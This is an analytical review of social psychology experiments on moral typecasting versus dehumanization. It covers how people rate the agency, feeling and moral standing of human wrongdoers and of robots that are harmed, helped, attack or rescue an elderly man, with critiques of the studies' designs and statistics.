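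Khamitov and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Bastian, Denson and Haslam in which participants read about crimes ranging from white-collar crime to child molestation. Participants saw less of both sets of qualities in criminals who had committed worse crimes, and they wanted harsher punishment for criminals they dehumanized more.

Typecasting predicts that doing good and doing bad have the same effect on how people see someone, while dehumanization applies only to wrongdoers. The table compares each agent with a neutral person.

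| Agent | Account | Perceived agency | Perceived capacity to feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harm | Typecasting | Higher | Lower |
| Does harm | Dehumanization | Lower | Lower |
| Does good | Typecasting | Higher | Lower |
| Does good | Dehumanization | Not lower | Not lower |

A finding that people think a killer feels little pain would fit both typecasting and dehumanization. Agency ratings can distinguish the two accounts, because typecasting predicts that people see more agency in someone who harms another, while dehumanization predicts that they see less. For someone who does good, the better test is how much people think he feels. Typecasting also implies that a wrongdoer's perceived agency rises as his perceived capacity to feel falls, whereas dehumanization implies that both fall together.

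### Six studies of harmful agents

Khamitov and colleagues tested the agency predictions on 542 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about and rated only one agent, with no other character for comparison.

The agency scale used the seven agency items from the 2007 survey, such as planning, memory and self-control. Five other questions measured moral standing, meaning how much others ought to protect the agent's interests. For example, participants rated how wrong it would be to harm the agent or steal from him, and how much compassion he deserved.

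In Study 1, all participants read about John, a 23-year-old with brown hair and blue eyes. In one version, he mugs people at night, often leaves them injured, and cheats on his girlfriend. In another, he provides people with food and shelter and is loyal to his girlfriend. In the third, he works in retail. Participants rated the mugger by far the lowest in agency.

The table gives average ratings, out of 7, in the same order as the agents. It leaves out Study 2a because that study's main results adjust for how much participants liked the agent.

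| Study | Participants | Agents | Agency | Moral standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Mugger; retail worker; charity helper | 3.35; 5.06; 5.95 | 4.02; 5.89; 6.12 |
| 2b | 90 | Man who spikes burgers with hot sauce; perfume seller; animal shelter volunteer | 4.44; 5.65; 5.29 | 4.46; 6.03; 6.06 |
| 3 | 98 | Maker of extra-harmful cigarettes; of cigarettes; of less harmful cigarettes | 4.03; 4.19; 4.79 | 4.07; 4.96; 4.81 |
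| 4 | 84 | Would-be bus hijacker; fraudster; teacher | 3.60; 4.14; 5.86 | 3.94; 4.13; 6.33 |
| 5 | 114 | Mugger who does it for fun; mugger who needs food | 3.26; 3.79 | 3.80; 4.63 |

Khamitov and colleagues write that harmful agents were seen as having less agency than neutral and benevolent ones "across six studies", but only four of the studies compare a wrongdoer with somebody innocent. The wrongdoer was seen as having less agency in all four. Of the other two, Study 3 has only cigarette companies and Study 5 has only muggers.

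Study 3 is also weaker than it looks. Participants attributed about as much agency to the maker of more harmful cigarettes as to the maker whose cigarettes came without a health comparison. They attributed more only to the maker of less harmful cigarettes, perhaps because a safer product suggests that somebody thought about it.

Some of the agency items nearly guarantee the result. Someone who has just read that John mugs people has good reason to doubt that he is "trying to do the right thing", and the items on self-restraint and other people's feelings are almost as closely tied to the story. But these three items can hardly explain the whole gap in Study 1. The mugger's average was 1.71 points below the retail worker's, which adds up to 12 points over seven items. To account for the full gap, each of the three would have had to drop by 4 points, from about 5 to the bottom of the scale.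 Participants must have rated the mugger lower on other items too, such as planning or memory, even though mugging people isn't evidence of a poor memory.

The result for the fraudster in Study 4 is even stranger. Participants rated his agency 1.72 points below the teacher's, even though taking almost $127,000 from six clients over more than two years requires some planning. They may have disliked him and therefore rated him low on any quality that sounds like a compliment.

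### Harm and dislike

Khamitov and colleagues ran Studies 2a and 2b to rule out this explanation. The 96 participants in Study 2a read about a Miami taxi driver who spends his evenings torturing stray cats and dogs, delivering food to the needy, or playing the guitar. After adjustment for how much participants liked the driver, the torturer still received lower agency ratings than the other two. But the overall difference in agency was only just significant (p = .037), and the differences in moral standing disappeared.

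The adjustment is hard to trust anyway, because participants' ratings of harmfulness and likeability correlated at −.90. Hardly anyone liked the animal torturer, so these data provide little basis for estimating what people would think of a likeable one.

Study 2b included a character who was meant to be such a person. David is a vegetarian who enjoys it when meat eaters suffer and secretly puts extra-spicy hot sauce in their hamburgers, though his friends find him witty and fun. Participants liked him less than either of the other versions of David.

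The comparison between the two harmless Davids is more informative. One sells perfume and is good company, while the other volunteers at an animal shelter and annoys his friends by trying to change what they eat. Participants liked the perfume seller much more (5.32 versus 3.76) but rated the two men similarly on agency. So being annoying does not much lower how much agency people see in someone, and the low agency ratings for harmful men probably reflect more than dislike.

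In Study 5, Khamitov and colleagues tested two possible reasons why people see a wrongdoer as low in agency. People may infer low agency from the act, because only an irrational or impulsive person would do such a thing. Or people who want to punish someone may deny him a full mind so that they can do it without feeling guilty. The researchers varied whether John mugged someone for fun or to get money for food, and whether the victim was a gang member or the participant's own mother.

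Participants gave John less agency when he mugged someone for fun than when he needed the money for food, as the inference explanation predicts. They wanted revenge much more when he robbed their own mother (5.33 against 3.34), but this did not change how much agency they gave him. Both changes made him seem less human on a separate measure of dehumanization, which asked whether he seemed cold like a robot or unrestrained like an animal. The agency results therefore favor the inference explanation, but the evidence is weak. The difference in agency was only just significant (p = .038), and participants found the mugging irrational even when John needed the money for food.

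Study 5 also measured experience, with eleven items from the 2007 survey. People who saw more agency in John also tended to see more experience in him (r = .62). This correlation does not rule out typecasting, but it fits dehumanization better. Khamitov and colleagues report a similar pattern in the 2007 survey itself. When other researchers reanalyzed those data without forcing the two dimensions to be uncorrelated, agency and experience correlated at about .90.

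### From low agency to low moral standing

Khamitov and colleagues argue that people care less about protecting wrongdoers partly because they see them as having less agency. They used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the agent's conduct on moral standing into the part that goes through agency ratings and the rest. In Study 1, each step from the charity helper to the retail worker to the mugger lowered moral standing by 0.48 points through agency and by another 0.63 points in other ways. The share that went through agency ranged from about a fifth in Studies 2b and 3 to about four fifths in Study 2a.

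These numbers depend on the assumption that participants judged the mugger's mind before his moral standing. Participants gave both ratings within minutes of each other, so they may have first decided that he deserved little protection and then rated his mind lower to match. Study 3 gives another reason for caution, because low agency did not reduce the ordinary cigarette company's moral standing. Participants rated that company about as low in agency as the extra-harmful one, but about as high in moral standing as the maker of less harmful cigarettes.

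### Blame can rise while self-control falls

A defender of typecasting can reply that Khamitov and colleagues measured the wrong kind of agency. Their scale covers agency as a dimension of mind, whereas typecasting concerns moral agency. A drunk who punches a stranger shows very little self-control, and people blame him for that. They could see him as having more moral agency but less general agency than before.

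Khamitov and colleagues accept part of this reply. They point out that people can blame someone who acted on impulse, and that an act can be intentional without much reasoning behind it. None of their studies measured blame or intention, so they can't show that people attribute less of either to wrongdoers. Participants in Study 5 wanted revenge on the man who robbed their mother even though they attributed little agency to him, and people seldom want revenge on someone they consider blameless.

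The reply therefore answers the strongest reading of the six studies, but Gray and Wegner themselves tied moral agency to the broader dimension of mind. Gray also wrote in 2010 that people who do moral deeds, "whether laudable or heinous", seem higher in agency and lower in experience. If agency means only blame and intention, the claim that wrongdoers seem more agentic becomes close to trivial. People of course blame a mugger more than a retail worker, and Khamitov and colleagues add that observers see intention in almost anyone who acts, whether or not the act is harmful.

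The narrower definition also fits poorly with the original studies of children and disabled adults. In those studies, people seem to assign less responsibility because they think the person understands less or has less self-control. People also see less self-control in muggers, but blame them more. A theory that treats both findings as results about "agency" has to explain why the same mental capacities matter in one case and not in the other.

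Another possible defense of the theory is that typecasting concerns power. In an experiment that Gray published in 2010, people who wrote about a fictional character harming someone then held up a weight for longer than people who wrote about ordinary work. But this measured the participants' own strength, not their judgments of anyone else's. In Study 2a of Khamitov and colleagues, participants also rated the taxi driver on traits such as "potent" and "tenacious". After adjustment for likeability, the animal torturer scored lower than the man who delivered food, and no higher than the guitarist.

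Khamitov and colleagues suggest that typecasting may still hold for people who do good, because participants attributed more agency to benevolent agents than to neutral ones. Their data support this only weakly. On the seven-item scale, the charity helper in Study 1 scored higher than the retail worker, but the benevolent and neutral men in Studies 2a and 2b did not differ significantly.

The ratings of moral standing are harder for typecasting to explain. Questions about how wrong it would be to harm a man or steal from him measure perceived moral patiency more directly than a question about hot coffee does. If good deeds made people see a man as less of a patient, the charity helper and the animal shelter volunteer should have scored lower than the neutral men, but they scored 6.12 and 6.06, compared with 5.89 and 6.03 for the neutral men.

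This result may not rule out typecasting, because some of the questions concern what a man deserves, and people may believe that a kind man feels less pain but still deserves more protection. The six studies did not measure how much participants thought people who do good can feel, so the evidence that such people are seen as less able to suffer still comes from Gray and Wegner's own experiments.

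## Robots harmed or helped in written and pictured scenarios

Nearly everyone agrees that scalding coffee hurts a man, so studies of human targets mostly compare how much it hurts different men. But people start out doubting that robots feel anything, which makes robots useful for testing dyadic completion. It predicts that an observer who sees someone harm or help a robot will begin to see a mind in it. Typecasting also predicts that the robot will then seem less able to do right or wrong.

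### A robot named George

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, tested completion with a corpse, a robot and a patient in a vegetative state. Participants read a story in which someone either deliberately harmed one of the three or did not. In one story, described in Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind*, a corrupt nurse starved the patient. Participants attributed more mind to the corpse, the robot and the patient when someone deliberately harmed them.

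The robot in the study, George, could make several thousand movements and detect and show emotions such as happiness, surprise and fear. Depending on the version participants read, its caretaker, Dr. Richardson, regularly re-oiled its circuits or stabbed a scalpel into its sensors because he envied its creator. Participants who read about the stabbing thought George was more capable of feeling pain, and saw more mind in it generally, than those who read about the re-oiling.

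This seems to contradict typecasting, because "mind" here included agency as well as experience. But Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, point out that Ward and colleagues made agency part of one overall index. A higher score on that index doesn't show how much each part rose.

In a fifth experiment, the victim was a fully conscious woman named Sharon. Participants who read that her boss physically abused her saw her as less aware and less able to feel pain than did participants whose story had no abuse, Live Science reports. Ward and colleagues connect this to dehumanization, and argue that harm leads people to see more mind in a victim who seems to have none and less in one who clearly has one. The rating scale could explain part of this contrast, since a corpse's score has little room to fall and a healthy woman's has little room to rise, but it would not explain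 why Sharon's score fell.

Sharon is also a problem for typecasting, which predicts that a victim will seem more sensitive than other people. Gray and Wegner's participants did expect Michael to feel more pain than Jeffrey, who had framed him. But they may have thought that Jeffrey felt less pain than most people, rather than that Michael felt more.

### Two larger replications

Marieke Wieringa and colleagues repeated the George experiment twice, with 429 participants and then 677, in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. Some participants read the original description of George, and others read that it had no emotional abilities. The first experiment kept the original wording for the stabbing. The second removed envy as the motive, because a man who stabs a robot out of envy may really be attacking its creator. In the new version, Dr. Richardson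 had created George himself and stabbed it because he was bored with maintaining it.

The result for pain replicated, though the effect was small. Participants rated the stabbed robot's capacity for pain about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.4 points higher in the second. These differences were roughly 0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for the smallest effect in the 2013 paper. Participants still generally disagreed that George could feel pain, whatever happened to it. Its emotional abilities had a larger effect than the stabbing, adding about 0.8 points in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second.

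The wider result did not replicate, as stabbing George made no overall difference to how much mind participants saw in it. According to Wieringa and colleagues, two opposite effects canceled out. The stabbing made George seem more capable of pain, and participants who saw more capacity for pain also saw more mind. This indirect effect added 0.13 points in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. But among participants who saw the same capacity for pain, those who read about the stabbing saw less mind, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second.

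Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people may react to the robot's suffering at first and then justify the harm by denying that it has a mind. In *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, Grundke, Stein and Appel (2023) found a similar split in how much people liked a robot they saw in a harmful situation. Empathy made people like it more, but the rest of the situation's effect on liking was negative. A simpler explanation for George is also possible, since a scalpel could break a robot's sensors and so make it seem less able to sense or feel anything.

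Wieringa and colleagues also analyzed agency. George's average agency score was about 0.1 points lower after the stabbing in the first experiment and almost the same in the second. When the researchers held perceived pain constant, the differences were 0.15 and 0.19 points. Neither was statistically significant, though the second was close (p = .08). The scores were near the middle of the scale, so they could have dropped further. Participants who thought George could feel more pain also tended to rate its agency slightly higher.

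This apparent evidence against typecasting comes from a flawed comparison, because George was a patient in both versions, harmed in one and helped in the other. Re-oiling a robot's circuits is a way of looking after it, and participants rated it as somewhat morally right (5.14 and 5.15 out of 7). Typecasting predicts that both kinds of patient will seem less agentic, so it doesn't predict a difference between them. Wieringa and colleagues recommend adding a version in which Dr. Richardson does nothing to the robot.

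### Repairing a housework robot

Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, studied help instead of harm and included a roughly neutral version. They sent an online survey in Japanese to acquaintances of the research team and analyzed responses from 129 people with a median age of 20.

In the story, a relative of the participant owns a humanlike robot, HK-12, which cleans, does the washing and plays with the children. One day the participant visits and finds the housework undone and HK-12 moving its hands and arms about to no purpose. The story then continues in one of four ways:

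| | Help | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Participant acts | You worry about HK-12 and repair it with a screwdriver | You move HK-12 to the next room |
| Relative acts | Your relative worries about HK-12 and repairs it with a screwdriver | Your relative moves HK-12 to the next room |

Participants then rated HK-12 from 1 to 7 on the 18 capacities from the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues. A factor analysis sorted them into the same two groups as in that survey, with 11 under experience and seven under agency. Tanibe and colleagues were mainly interested in pleasure, because they reasoned that if people expect a victim to feel pain, they should expect a beneficiary to feel pleasure.

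Participants who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it (p = .004). When the relative acted instead, ratings did not differ significantly between repairing and moving (p = .87). Among participants who imagined acting themselves, scores on the full experience scale were also higher for repairing, but not significantly (p = .087). The finding therefore depends on one question, answered by about half of a small sample.

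Imagining the repair also made participants agree more with statements such as that it is morally wrong to harm HK-12, and made them more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked. Tanibe and colleagues found that the pleasure ratings statistically accounted for both changes. Imagining the repair did not make participants more reluctant to hit the robot with a bat, but nearly all were already very reluctant to do that.

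Tanibe and colleagues think that helping the robot oneself matters because people know their own good intentions, which makes the pairing of helper and helped more obvious. The wording of the story may also explain the effect. Participants in the first version read that they "worried about HK-12", and someone who has just imagined worrying about a robot may credit it with feelings to make sense of the worry. The control version doesn't mention worrying, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the worry from that of the repair. HK-12's return to working order can't explain why only the participant's own repair had an effect, because the relative's repair also leaves it working.

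### Does the HK-12 study show typecasting?

Jaime Banks, who studies how people perceive robots at Syracuse University, cites the HK-12 experiment as a sign that typecasting extends to robots in written stories. Banks (2024), in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, contrasts it with her own video research, in which perceived moral agency and patiency rose together. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.)

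The published results do not support a typecasting interpretation, which would require participants who repaired HK-12 to see less agency in it than those who moved it. Tanibe and colleagues averaged the seven agency ratings into a score, but they report no test of whether helping changed it. They also didn't ask how much blame or praise HK-12 would deserve for anything it did. The results don't show that perceived mind rose in general either, since even the result for experience as a whole was not significant.

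The paper by Tanibe and colleagues supports a narrower claim, that people who imagine helping a robot see it as more capable of pleasure. This is dyadic completion, as Tanibe and colleagues say. Earlier in her own paper, Banks cites the same experiment for a claim much closer to the data, that seeing a robot benefit from kindness leads people to attribute more mind to it.

The mistake makes two pieces of research on robots appear to conflict. If the HK-12 study had shown an inverse relation, researchers would need to explain why text led to the opposite result from the videos, which showed a positive relation. Tanibe and colleagues published their dataset, so anyone could run the missing test on agency, although a sample this small would probably miss a modest drop.

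### Burns, tasers and flowers

Written stories leave participants to imagine the robot and its injuries. In *Avatars in Pain*, Swiderska and Küster (2018) instead showed people pictures of robotic and human-like avatars (computer-generated figures), with or without a facial wound. People saw more mind in the wounded avatars, whether robotic or human-like, and regardless of how much mind they saw in the unharmed versions.

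Participants therefore attributed more mind to the human-like avatars when they were injured, but less to Sharon when she was abused. The difference may be that Sharon's story includes an abuser, while a wound by itself could come from an accident. But that explanation is a problem for dyadic completion, because an accident has no moral agent and so no dyad to complete. A simpler possibility is that an injury makes people think about pain, which makes them think about minds.

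Swiderska and Küster also measured agency and compared the wounded avatars with unharmed ones. Wounded avatars seemed more capable of pain and drew more empathy, and both responses were associated with higher agency ratings, whereas typecasting predicts lower ones. As with George, some participants may have seen more of every quality in the avatar than others did, which would link pain to agency without either causing the other.

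Two years later, Küster and Swiderska varied the injury and the intentions of the person nearby separately. Each of 253 participants saw one of eight pictures, in which a hand pointed a taser or a flower at an avatar. The avatar was robotic or human, and its face was unharmed or burned on one side. In a follow-up with 28 people, everyone recognized the weapon and the flower, and 27 understood the intentions behind them.

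The researchers expected the burn to add mind to the robot and take it away from the human, as in Ward and colleagues' experiments. They measured mind with nine items on experience and consciousness, each rated from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| Avatar | Object in the hand | Unharmed face | Burned face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic | Taser | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| Robotic | Flower | 2.26 | 2.42 |
| Human | Taser | 4.19 | 4.42 |
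| Human | Flower | 4.05 | 5.37 |

Küster and Swiderska found that burned avatars received higher scores overall (p = .01) and that the human avatar scored much higher than the robotic one. They saw no sign that the burn's effect differed between the two avatars, and conclude that harm leads people to attribute more mind to both. But the burn raised the robot's score by only 0.28 points in the taser pictures and 0.16 in the flower pictures. With about 32 people per picture, differences that small could easily be chance. Most of the overall effect comes from the human with the flower, whose score rose by 1.32 points with the burn. Perhaps those participants imagined an apology or a visit to a patient.

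Whether the hand held a taser or a flower made no significant difference to perceived mind (p = .11). Completion predicts this, because good and bad intentions should both turn the avatar into a patient, but the same result would be expected if intentions had no effect. A picture without a hand could have helped distinguish between these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

Participants may also not have seen the robot pictures as very morally significant, and so had little reason to look for a victim. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), they rated pointing a taser at the robot 3.63, close to the neutral midpoint, and pointing one at the human 2.29. Participants in the replications rated stabbing George 2.33 and 2.72 on a similar scale.

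### Empathy and dehumanization

Küster and Swiderska also measured how much pain participants thought the avatar could feel, how much empathy they had for it, and how dehumanized it was. The burn raised both the pain and empathy ratings, which together accounted for its effect on perceived mind. The two contributed about equally, with 0.30 points through pain and 0.25 through empathy. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt that pain is as central as Ward and colleagues thought.

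The burn in the picture changed empathy but not dehumanization. Replacing the taser with the flower lowered dehumanization, from about 5.1 to 4.1 out of 7 for the robot, but did not change empathy.

Küster and Swiderska think this fits the dehumanization account better than typecasting. But the scale included items about treating the avatar as an object and as a means to an end, and someone who points a taser at a face is arguably doing both. Participants may have been describing the person holding the taser, in which case the scores are weak evidence of how they themselves saw the robot.

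The researchers also ran an exploratory analysis that held pain and empathy constant. Perceived mind was then slightly higher in the flower condition than in the taser condition (3.55 against 3.25), and lower dehumanization could explain the difference. Because the difference appeared only after the adjustment, it is more a hypothesis for another experiment than a finding.

None of this tests typecasting directly, because typecasting makes a prediction about the agency people see in moral patients, and Küster and Swiderska chose not to measure the avatars' agency. They explain that the avatars were patients, and researchers have treated agency as a property of moral agents.

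### Testing typecasting with a robot that does nothing

Typecasting predicts that people will see more pain or pleasure in a robot after someone harms or helps it. Completion predicts this too, as does the idea that people see more of every mental capacity in a robot once they start to care about it, in which case agency and experience would rise together. Finding the effect, however large, therefore can't show whether typecasting is true.

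Researchers can still test one half of typecasting with a robot that is only acted on, by checking whether it then seems less of a moral agent. Agency ratings measure this only indirectly, because George may seem just as able to plan and remember after the stabbing, yet less to blame for what it does next. Gray and Wegner avoided this problem with Michael by asking about blame for a later, unrelated act.

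In a similar experiment with George, Dr. Richardson could insult the robot in one version, praise it in another and walk past it in a third. George would later give a patient the wrong pills, and participants would say how much it was to blame. Typecasting predicts that they would blame George less after the insult or the praise than after Dr. Richardson walked past. Using an insult would avoid the problem of broken sensors. None of the studies of George, HK-12 or the avatars tested a prediction of this kind.

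Even that experiment would not test the other half of typecasting, which is whether doing good or harm makes a robot seem less able to feel. The robot itself has to act to test that, as it does in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020).

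## Robots that attack or rescue a person

In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster put a robot in the agent's role. They believe theirs is the first systematic research to make a robot the wrongdoer in a moral dyad. Their three experiments use much the same story, presented in text, still pictures and animation. An elderly man trips or starts to fall, and a robot attacks him, tries to help him or does nothing useful.

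Typecasting predicts that an attacker and a helper will seem higher in agency and lower in experience than a robot that does neither good nor harm. Gray suggests in *Moral Transformation* that harm may bring more agency than help, because hurting someone means overcoming social pressure and one's own conscience. The dehumanization account predicts that the attacker will seem lower in both agency and experience, but doesn't predict that a helper will seem lower in either.

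Research on anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in nonhuman things, suggests a third prediction, that attacking a person could make a robot seem to have more of a mind. People tend to see more mind in a thing when it unexpectedly behaves like a human, and an attack would be unexpected to the many people who believe that robots should be unable to hurt anyone.

### An attack described in words

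In Experiment 1, 125 participants read about social robots and their possible use as caregivers. They then read a story in which an old man trips while walking, and a caregiver robot either attacks him or fails to support him. Some versions described only what the robot did, and others also described its internal states, but the added description did not significantly change the ratings.

In all three experiments, participants rated the robot's agency on seven items, such as planning its actions, remembering events and understanding right from wrong. Seven more items measured experience. They covered personality, desire, feelings, emotions, pleasure, hunger and fear, but not pain, which was the main measure of patiency in Gray and Wegner's studies. Two other items measured the robot's consciousness of itself and of the people and world around it.

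Participants attributed less agency (p = .011) and less consciousness (p = .031) to the robot that attacked than to the one that failed to help. The test statistics imply a gap in agency of just under half a standard deviation. Attributed experience did not differ significantly (p = .39).

The agency result contradicts typecasting and fits dehumanization, but dehumanization also predicts lower ratings of experience. People usually rate a robot's capacity to feel near the bottom of the scale, so those ratings may have had little room to fall.

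Swiderska and Küster call the attack intentional harm and the failure to help accidental harm, but participants gave the two similar ratings for intention. On a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), the attack averaged 2.86 and the failure to help 2.40 (p = .23). Participants thought the attack was much more wrong, rating it 2.42 on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), compared with 4.38 for the failure to help.

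This makes Experiment 1 a poor test of typecasting, because a robot that attacks someone by accident is hardly a moral agent. Readers who thought the attack was accidental probably imagined a malfunction. A malfunctioning robot is worse at controlling its actions, which is one of the abilities the agency scale measures. The lower rating may therefore be a sensible judgment about a broken machine rather than a sign of dehumanization.

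### A club and outstretched arms

Experiment 2 replaced the text with pictures so participants didn't have to imagine the scene. Each of the 112 participants saw a humanlike robot and an elderly man who was about to fall. The robot was either attacking him with a club, stretching its arms out toward him, or not responding. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

| Rating | Attacks | Reaches out to help | Does not respond |
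|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 2.67 | 3.39 | 2.42 |
| Activity | 4.87 | 4.13 | 4.05 |
| Morally right | 2.08 | 5.21 | 3.59 |
| Intentional | 5.89 | 4.71 | 4.92 |

This time participants did see the attack as intentional, but their ratings of the three robots did not differ significantly in agency (p = .26) or consciousness (p = .35).

Typecasting predicts that doing good makes an agent seem less able to feel, which is hard to reconcile with the helper's score for experience. Participants thought it could feel more than the unresponsive robot, by almost a full point (p = .008). They also thought that reaching out was morally better than not responding, so the result can't be explained by the gesture having no moral meaning for them. The low scores don't explain the difference either, because being near the bottom of the scale would only make a decrease harder to detect.

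The defender could point out that the scale had no question about pain. People might think that a robot feels concern for a falling man but no pain from a dent in its own arm. However, Gray and Wegner's prediction covers pleasure as well as pain, and the scale included pleasure.

Dehumanization doesn't explain the pattern either. Swiderska and Küster write that participants again denied the malevolent robot certain mental states, but that is true only compared with the robot that helped. The malevolent robot scored slightly higher on experience than the robot that did nothing. The experiment therefore supports the claim that helping makes a robot seem more capable of feeling better than it supports the claim that attacking makes a robot seem less capable of it.

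People may simply infer feelings from what a robot does, and a robot that reaches for a falling man looks as if it cares about him. Swiderska and Küster suggest that the robot's face may also have contributed. Participants could have read its expression as fear for the man, and fear is one of the items on the experience scale.

The statistical evidence is also weak. The overall test, which covered experience, agency and consciousness together, was only marginal (p = .070). Researchers often require a significant overall result before testing each measure separately, because three separate tests raise the risk of a false positive.

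The experience result also involves comparisons between three robots, and recalculating from the averages suggests that the paper's p-values don't correct for multiple comparisons. With a standard correction, the difference between the helper and the unresponsive robot, which is a problem for typecasting, remains significant (p is about .02). The difference between the helper and the attacker, which supports dehumanization, is no longer significant (p rises from .048 to about .14).

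The lack of a difference in agency doesn't show that Experiment 1 was wrong. With about 37 people per picture, a gap as large as the one in Experiment 1 would reach significance only about half the time.

The attacking robot did score higher than the other two robots on activity, measured by the traits vigorous, willful, tenacious, potent, active and energetic. Khamitov and colleagues had used the same traits as a second measure of agency for the taxi driver who tortured animals. The robot's scores fit typecasting, unlike the driver's.

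Swiderska and Küster reply that these traits describe what people can see rather than what they infer about a mind. This is reasonable, because swinging a club does look energetic, though "willful" describes more than movement. It would also be unfair to count the activity scale as a measure of agency only when its results favor dehumanization. Swiderska and Küster further suggest that the club may have drawn attention away from the robot's inner life, but the experiment did not test this.

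### A kick in the back

Swiderska and Küster used animation in Experiment 3 to remove the club, and they added a human agent. Each of 129 participants watched one of four clips, in which a robot or a human either attacked or rescued an elderly man. The attacker kicked the man in the back and he fell. The rescuer ran toward him as he started to fall and knelt next to him.

The table compares robots with humans and attackers with rescuers. The gaps are given in standard deviations (SD) and are estimated from the paper's test statistics, since its text doesn't give the averages.

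| Rating | Robot | Human | Attack compared with rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's experience | 2.91 | 5.32 | Lower, by about 0.5 SD |
| Agent's agency | 4.35 | 4.50 (not significant) | Lower, by about 0.9 SD |
| Agent's consciousness | 4.41 | 4.49 (not significant) | Lower, by about 0.8 SD |
| Elderly man's suffering | 5.68 | 6.09 | Higher (6.41 against 5.38) |

Participants saw less agency, experience and consciousness in the attackers than in the rescuers. The gap in agency was large, roughly one point on the seven-point scale. The effect did not differ detectably between robots and humans (p = .71), but with about 32 people per clip, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

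This result is the paper's best evidence against typecasting, which predicts that good and bad agents will seem similarly high in agency. Participants rated the attack as very wrong (1.61) and very intentional (6.30), and these ratings did not differ significantly between the robot and the human. A malfunction is therefore a less likely explanation than in Experiment 1.

But Experiment 3 had no neutral agent, so the gap could reflect a lower rating for the attacker or a higher one for the rescuer. Someone who runs to a falling man shows that he noticed the fall, understood what it meant and decided what to do. A kick shows less of this, so participants may have raised only the rescuer's rating. The result would support dehumanization only if the attacker scored lower than an agent who walked past.

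The rescue also seems to have confused some viewers. Participants rated its moral rightness at only 4.89 on average, though their answers varied widely (a standard deviation of 2.02), and its intentionality at 4.52, close to the midpoint. The agent comes running just as the man starts to fall, so some participants may have wondered whether it helped cause the fall.

The intention ratings could also support typecasting, since Gray and Wegner counted intention as part of moral agency. The attackers were rated higher than the rescuers on intention (6.30 against 4.52) and lower on experience, which is the inverse relation between agency and experience that typecasting predicts.

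The defender would still have to explain why the attackers differed from the rescuers. One possible reason is that participants rated the kick further from morally neutral than the rescue (an average of 2.39 points from the midpoint of the scale, compared with 0.89), so the kick may have put the agent more firmly in a moral role. That could explain the attackers' lower experience ratings, but not their lower score on the full agency scale, which Gray and Wegner themselves linked to moral agency.

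Participants' average rating of the human agent's consciousness was oddly low, at 4.49. This was about the same as the robot's rating, and not far above neutral on whether a man is aware of himself and his surroundings. Participants may have been rating a computer-generated figure rather than the man it represented. If so, the clips with a human agent provide little evidence about how people see real wrongdoers.

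### The old man's suffering

Participants thought the elderly man was more likely to suffer when the other character was human than when it was a robot (p = .016). Swiderska and Küster conclude that the same physical harm seems to cause more suffering when a human inflicts it. They suggest that this may be the reverse of what Ward and colleagues found with George, because harm may seem less serious when the attacker has a lesser mind.

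The evidence for this is limited because the averages of 5.68 and 6.09 combine the attack and rescue clips, and the paper reports no separate comparison for the attack. Part of the difference could come from the rescue clips, if people thought a man with a robot kneeling beside him would suffer less.

The robot lacked experience, but participants gave it nearly as much agency as the human, so it also wasn't a lesser mind in the way that dyadic completion requires. People may think a kick is more upsetting when it comes from someone who knows what pain is like, but the experiment didn't test this.

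Participants reported about the same empathy for the man whether he was with a robot or a human (p = .21). Their empathy was also about the same whether the agent kicked him or came to help him (p = .81), so the empathy scale may not have been very sensitive to what happened in the clips.

### Did participants dehumanize the robot?

Swiderska and Küster conclude that their results consistently favor dehumanization over typecasting and anthropomorphism. They have a good case against anthropomorphism, since participants never saw significantly more mind in the attacking robot than in the others. Their case against typecasting is also fairly good, though it depends mostly on the agency scale in Experiment 3 and the helpful robot in Experiment 2.

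The case for dehumanization is weaker. None of the three mind scales showed a significant effect in all three experiments. The attacker scored lower on agency in Experiments 1 and 3, and lower on experience than the helper in Experiments 2 and 3. Experiment 1 was the only one in which participants rated an attacker significantly below a robot that did neither good nor deliberate harm, and they thought the attack in that experiment was mostly accidental.

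Dislike could also explain some of the results. The experiments did not measure liking, but Swiderska and Küster asked participants how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt. The attacking robot scored 4.18 on this measure and the helpful one 2.84, while the human attacker scored 4.87 and the human helper 2.47. (The paper prints these figures under Experiment 2, but they must belong to Experiment 3, the only one with a human agent.) This unease may also have lowered the attackers' mind ratings.

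The researchers also inferred dehumanization from the low mind ratings instead of measuring it separately. When Küster and Swiderska measured it separately in the study with the taser and the flower, dehumanization and mind ratings did not change together.

Participants in the three experiments weren't asked whether the robot was to blame, whether it deserved punishment or how wrong it would be to damage it, so the results can't show whether people care less about a robot after it attacks someone.

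Ratings of mind are a poor substitute for asking these questions. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarizes research in which people held a robot more responsible for its decisions in moral dilemmas when they thought it had more agency or experience. If that pattern applied here, the attacking robot's low agency would reduce its share of the blame.

But Khamitov and colleagues note that low agency can also increase blame, because an offender with poor judgment or self-control looks like a continuing threat. If a robot kicks an old man, people might want it scrapped because they think it hardly knows right from wrong.

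## Studies that showed a real robot

The experiments described so far presented robots only in text, drawings and animation. In a 2022 online experiment, Jaime Banks, Kevin Koban and Brad Haggadone showed participants videos of people treating a physical robot well or badly. Participants who saw more moral agency in the robot also saw more moral patiency in it, whereas typecasting predicts that they would see less.

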